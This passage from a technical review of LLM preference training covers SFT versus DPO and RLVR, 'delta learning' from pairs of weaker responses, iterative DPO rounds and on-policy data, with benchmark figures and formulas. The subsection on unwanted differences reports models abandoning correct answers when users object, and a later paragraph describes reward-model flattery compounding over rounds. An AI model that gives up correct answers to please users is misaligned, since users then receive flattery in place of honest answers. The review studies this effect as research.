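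The SFT loss can rise even when the model's responses improve, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Under these assumptions, $C(\beta)$ is the KL divergence from the supervised model to the final one. A model that fits its data perfectly has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change must raise it. Suppose 60% of the training responses to a prompt are good and the other 40% are slightly worse, with a reward 0.1 lower. At β = 0.1, reinforcement learning raises the share of good responses to 80%, and the SFT loss rises from 0.67 to 0.78 because the model no longer matches the 60/40 split in its data.

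For the reverse order, with SFT after reinforcement learning, Niu and colleagues assume that reinforcement learning has reached a local maximum of the reward, that moving away from it lowers the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, and that SFT moves the model by at least some minimum amount. These assumptions almost directly imply that SFT lowers the reward. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that could still improve, and SFT on better answers than that model can write might raise its reward.

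In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B was trained to judge whether English sentences were grammatical, using SFT and GRPO in both orders. When GRPO followed SFT, the SFT loss on test examples rose sharply and ended above the base model's. When SFT followed GRPO, accuracy dropped to about 67%, below the base model's 69%. The drop in accuracy is a real loss of ability, but the rise in SFT loss may not be, because the model can become less likely to write the exact training response and still judge the sentence correctly.

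## How preference training can go beyond the supervised model

A model can improve by training on preference pairs in which both responses are worse than its own. SFT can't do this, because it teaches the model to copy its examples. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect delta learning, after the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected response. If the effect holds widely, the mediocre chosen replies in a dataset like HH limit later training less than they seem to.

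### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response written by models rated about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining data. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0 for the smaller model and from 63.9 to 56.1 for the larger one. DPO on the same preference pairs instead raised the original averages slightly, to 59.0 and 64.5.

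A toy experiment shows the effect more clearly. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it averaged 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. With the preference reversed, it averaged 1.1, and with three headings in both responses of each pair, it averaged 6.1.

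The formula Pan and colleagues derived for the best DPO model accounts for both the gain and the overshoot, because it depends on the ratio between the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 50% of the time, while 30% of the chosen responses and 15% of the rejected ones are correct. SFT on the chosen responses would pull the model down towards 30%. DPO at β = 1 would multiply its odds of a correct answer by 2.4 and raise it to 71%. The pairs don't show where to stop, which does no harm when the model is learning to answer correctly but gives absurd results when it is learning to use headings.

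This calculation assumes that the model can increase correctness directly. In practice, the model has to generalise from the preference pairs, and it may learn to write longer answers instead of better ones.

#### Matching a much more expensive recipe

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at full scale on the supervised Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters. For the original preference data, the Allen Institute had collected responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost Geng and colleagues estimated at about $10,000. They kept the 271,000 prompts but generated every chosen response with a small model and every rejected response with an even smaller one, without using a judge. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks.

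| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various, mostly stronger | 63.0 |

The best of the small-model datasets matched the original. Some of that gain could be ordinary learning from a better model, though, because Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the Tülu model overall and twice as good at competition mathematics (63.1 against 31.2 on MATH). The smallest pair is more convincing evidence for delta learning. Training Tülu to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B over those from the 0.5B model raised its GSM8K score from 76.0% to 79.8%, even though the 1.5B model itself scores only 66.2%.

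Preference training can improve a model even when the chosen responses are its own. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7.

#### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues varied the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses by building 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored samples of the responses from 1 to 5. Results after DPO improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu, and DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model brought larger gains than SFT on responses from the 72B model.

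Two datasets made the model worse. Both used the 72B model's responses as the chosen ones, with rejected responses from the 32B model in one dataset and the 14B model in the other. In both cases, DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

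Geng and colleagues also found that improving the chosen responses added little once they were as good as the model's own. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered more than the gap in quality between chosen and rejected ones. The choice of benchmarks may explain why these results seem to conflict. The effect Pan and colleagues found was clearest on AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of which have fixed answers. Even on AlpacaEval, a model can outscore the one that wrote its chosen responses. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 17.8, and the Tülu model trained to prefer its responses scored 36.1.

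#### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The correct classifier is a direction $\theta^*$ in a space with many dimensions, and any other classifier's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. A student $\theta_0$ learns to prefer the labels of teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$. On average, each update moves it along the difference between the two teachers:

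$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Write $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ for the cosines of the angles that the teachers and the student make with $\theta^*$. The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. This is positive whenever $\theta_c$ is the better teacher, however poor both are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. Training helps if

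$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\big\langle \tilde\theta_0^{\perp},\,v^{\perp}\big\rangle>0$$

where $\tilde\theta_0$ is the student scaled to length 1 and ⊥ marks the part of a vector at right angles to $\theta^*$. The second term is large only if the teachers' errors line up with the student's own.

For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the first term is about 0.096. The second term is usually smaller, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers improve the student, provided training stops before the student fits the teachers' errors.

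The weak point is the assumption that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Language models learn from much the same web text, so they probably share many errors, and the difference between two teachers won't reliably correct them.

### What Olmo 3 took from the idea

The Allen Institute used delta learning for its next models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B lowered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO with those responses as the preferred ones and responses from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones raised it to 72.9. This shows that preference training can improve a model even when further SFT on the preferred responses makes it worse. It doesn't test whether weak responses can improve a stronger model, because Qwen3 32B averages 83.2.

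For the version that answers without lengthy reasoning, the developers first tried to improve their older data by using a better judge and better models to write the responses. The average score was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old data, probably because good models leave little contrast between responses. Always including weak models among the candidates and rejecting the worst response raised the average to 57.4. Pairs based on model size alone gave 57.6, and combining the two kinds of pairs gave 60.4.

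The same data didn't work immediately on every model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. DPO made the model worse until its developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the network's parts.

#### Unwanted differences grow too

Delta learning can amplify any difference between the two teachers. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often Olmo 3 7B gave up a correct answer when a user objected. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 objections of varying force. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO.

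Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When a student was trained with DPO on only the pairs from these two models, the rate at which it gave in rose to 35%. With the labels reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%. SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase. Across pairings of different teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate, much as one would expect from the formula of Pan and colleagues.

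None of the training examples shows an assistant giving in to an objection, and only 4% have more than one turn. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. A developer using delta learning should therefore test both teachers for unwanted habits and look at the ratio between the rates at which they show each one, since a habit that is uncommon in the stronger teacher can still spread if the weaker one hardly ever shows it.

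### Repeated rounds

Delta learning makes preference training less dependent on good examples. Training in several rounds loosens the hold of the reference model. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Have people, a reward model or an automatic check judge them, and form preference pairs.
3. Train the model on the pairs.
4. Make the result the new reference model and start again.

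In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the last step appears as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t+1)}=\pi_t$, where $\pi_t$ is the model after round $t$. Each round multiplies the odds between two responses by a factor that depends on their rewards and β, so with the same rewards and β throughout, the best model after $n$ rounds is

$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If a good kind of response has a probability of 0.1% and a reward advantage of 0.3, each round at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 20. Its probability rises to 2% after one round, 29% after two and 89% after three.

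In theory, a single round with β divided by three would produce the same model as three rounds. In practice, the rounds help because each one uses fresh samples from the current model. Among 10,000 responses from the original model, only about 10 would be of the good kind, so the judge would have few to compare with the rest. After one round, there would be about 200. The judge can also evaluate any new faults the model has developed, which a fixed dataset can't contain.

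*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests how the starting point of each DPO cycle affects the result. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a trait such as misanthropy grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous model and used it as the reference, but not when each cycle went back to the initial model.

#### Llama 3's six rounds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta built its Llama 3 assistants in six rounds. In each round, annotators compared responses from two models, rated how much better the preferred one was and could edit it further. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. It then sampled roughly 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and kept the one with the highest reward as a target for supervised fine-tuning.

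Meta next fine-tuned the *pretrained* model again on the new data, rather than starting from the weights of the earlier assistants. It then ran DPO at β = 0.1, mainly on the latest pairs. Improvements passed from one round to the next through the responses, so the supervised model got better each time. In a process like this, the first supervised mixture can hardly limit the results permanently.

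However, a model's own output isn't enough to improve it. When Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on its own code, the model didn't improve and sometimes got worse. Meta then ran and tested the code and had the model fix the code that failed, which added information the model didn't already have.

#### When the gains stop

Most of the benefit tends to come in the early rounds of training. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to tidy up formal proofs, got its best results after two or three rounds, and later rounds either didn't help or made the results worse. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran up to six rounds of DPO on a model that describes another network's internal activity in words. The descriptions improved a lot at first and then more slowly, while the model repeated itself more with each round. The researchers settled on four rounds.

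A single round of preference training also has a limit. In *video-SALMONN 2* (2025), a video-captioning model stopped improving after about 1,000 steps of DPO. Its developers say it had moved so far from the reference model that the reference model's samples were no longer useful, so they replaced the reference model periodically.

Mistakes compound just as improvements do. If a reward model scores flattery 0.1 points too high, six rounds at β = 0.1 multiply the odds of flattery by about 400. Human preferences can also form a cycle, as in the example of three volunteers ranking OpenAssistant replies. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that repeated DPO can then rotate between the responses without ever settling.

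### Whether the model should write its own pairs

On-policy pairs contain the mistakes that the model currently makes. If the model has never written anything like the rejected response, making that response less likely barely changes its behaviour. HH, SHP and OpenAssistant are all off-policy for a current model.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy data directly in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They ran two rounds of DPO with the same prompts and used the same preference model, PairRM, to label every pair. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores. Zephyr here is a Mistral 7B model after SFT only, while Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been through Meta's preference training.

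| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 gained about 10 points from each round of training on its own (on-policy) responses and almost nothing from a second round on other models' (off-policy) responses. Zephyr did best when trained first on other models' responses and then on its own. Phi-2 hardly improved with either kind of response.

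Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. A weak model first needs varied examples of what people prefer, because it seldom writes a good response itself. Once it writes good responses more often, its own responses become more useful for training. They suggest having the preference model compare the model's responses with the off-policy ones and training on whichever set wins more often. At the start, Llama 3's responses won 62% of the time, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. The rule chose correctly in almost every case, but it failed for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training, when off-policy data still helped more even though Zephyr's responses won 58% of the time.

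The gains from preference training also depend on more than the quality of the pairs. Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3 8B Instruct, which were better but less varied than those from UltraFeedback. In the first round, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's score only to 13.5, compared with 20.8 for UltraFeedback. But after a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on the Llama pairs brought the score to 29.3, compared with 23.8 for a second round on UltraFeedback. One possible reason is that UltraFeedback's responses come from many models of different strengths, which gives the wide gaps that delta learning needs.

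*InCo-DPO* (2025) found the same split. A supervised Mistral model learned more from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's responses than from its own, while Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B learned more from their own. The task may matter as well. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy data helps mainly on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference to open-ended writing.

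Developers don't need to sample new responses from the model after every update. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DPO with constantly refreshed responses did about as well as GRPO and much better than DPO on a fixed dataset. DPO with only occasional refreshes did nearly as well. For someone starting with a small supervised model and the older dialogue datasets, these results favour one round of preference training on the existing pairs, then further rounds on the model's own responses.

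### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tested whether RLVR adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, using pass@k on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models solved more problems when each had many attempts (large $k$).

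Suppose a base model solves every problem 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If reinforcement learning makes it always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the others, both figures become 60%. The trained model is far more useful, but there are fewer problems it can solve at all.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the reasoning the trained models produced. They conclude that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ways of reasoning.

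Mingjie Liu and co-authors at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, periodically replacing the reference model. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed at every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model, in this case by using a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones. This could work if practice on easier problems raises the success rate on the hard ones above zero, giving RLVR correct answers to reward.

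Olmo 3 is another case, though its gain came from DPO. Its pass@k on two AIME competitions rose for every $k$ up to 32 after delta learning, even though its entropy fell. The chosen responses came from a stronger model, so the gain fits what Yue and colleagues say about learning from another model's solutions.

#### What the measurements can establish

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with base models, so their result concerns a limit from pretraining. *ProRL* instead started from a model that had already undergone SFT on solutions from DeepSeek R1. Its gains show that reinforcement learning can improve a model beyond what it could do after SFT, but the pretrained model might already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems.

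Testing the base, supervised and final models on the same problems, with the same number of attempts, would separate the two limits. If only the base model solves a problem, later training removed an ability that the model had gained in pretraining. If the base and final models solve it but the supervised model doesn't, supervised fine-tuning suppressed an ability that reinforcement learning recovered. If only the final model solves it, reinforcement learning probably added the ability.

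A model that fails a problem many times may still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts in a test. A model can also get the right answer without valid reasoning. If it guesses the right number 1% of the time, its pass@256 on that problem, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, is 92%. Checking the reasoning removes lucky guesses, but few researchers can read hundreds of solutions to every problem.

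Comparing probabilities, as Yue and colleagues did, has a different weakness. A language model assigns every text a nonzero probability, so whether a text is "already within the base model" is a matter of degree.

Conversational replies usually can't be marked correct or incorrect, so a judge could instead pick the best of 64 replies from the supervised model and compare it with a single reply from the preference-trained model. If the single reply usually won, preference training would have done more than make the supervised model's good replies more common, at least by the judge's standards. If it usually lost, that might be all the training had done.
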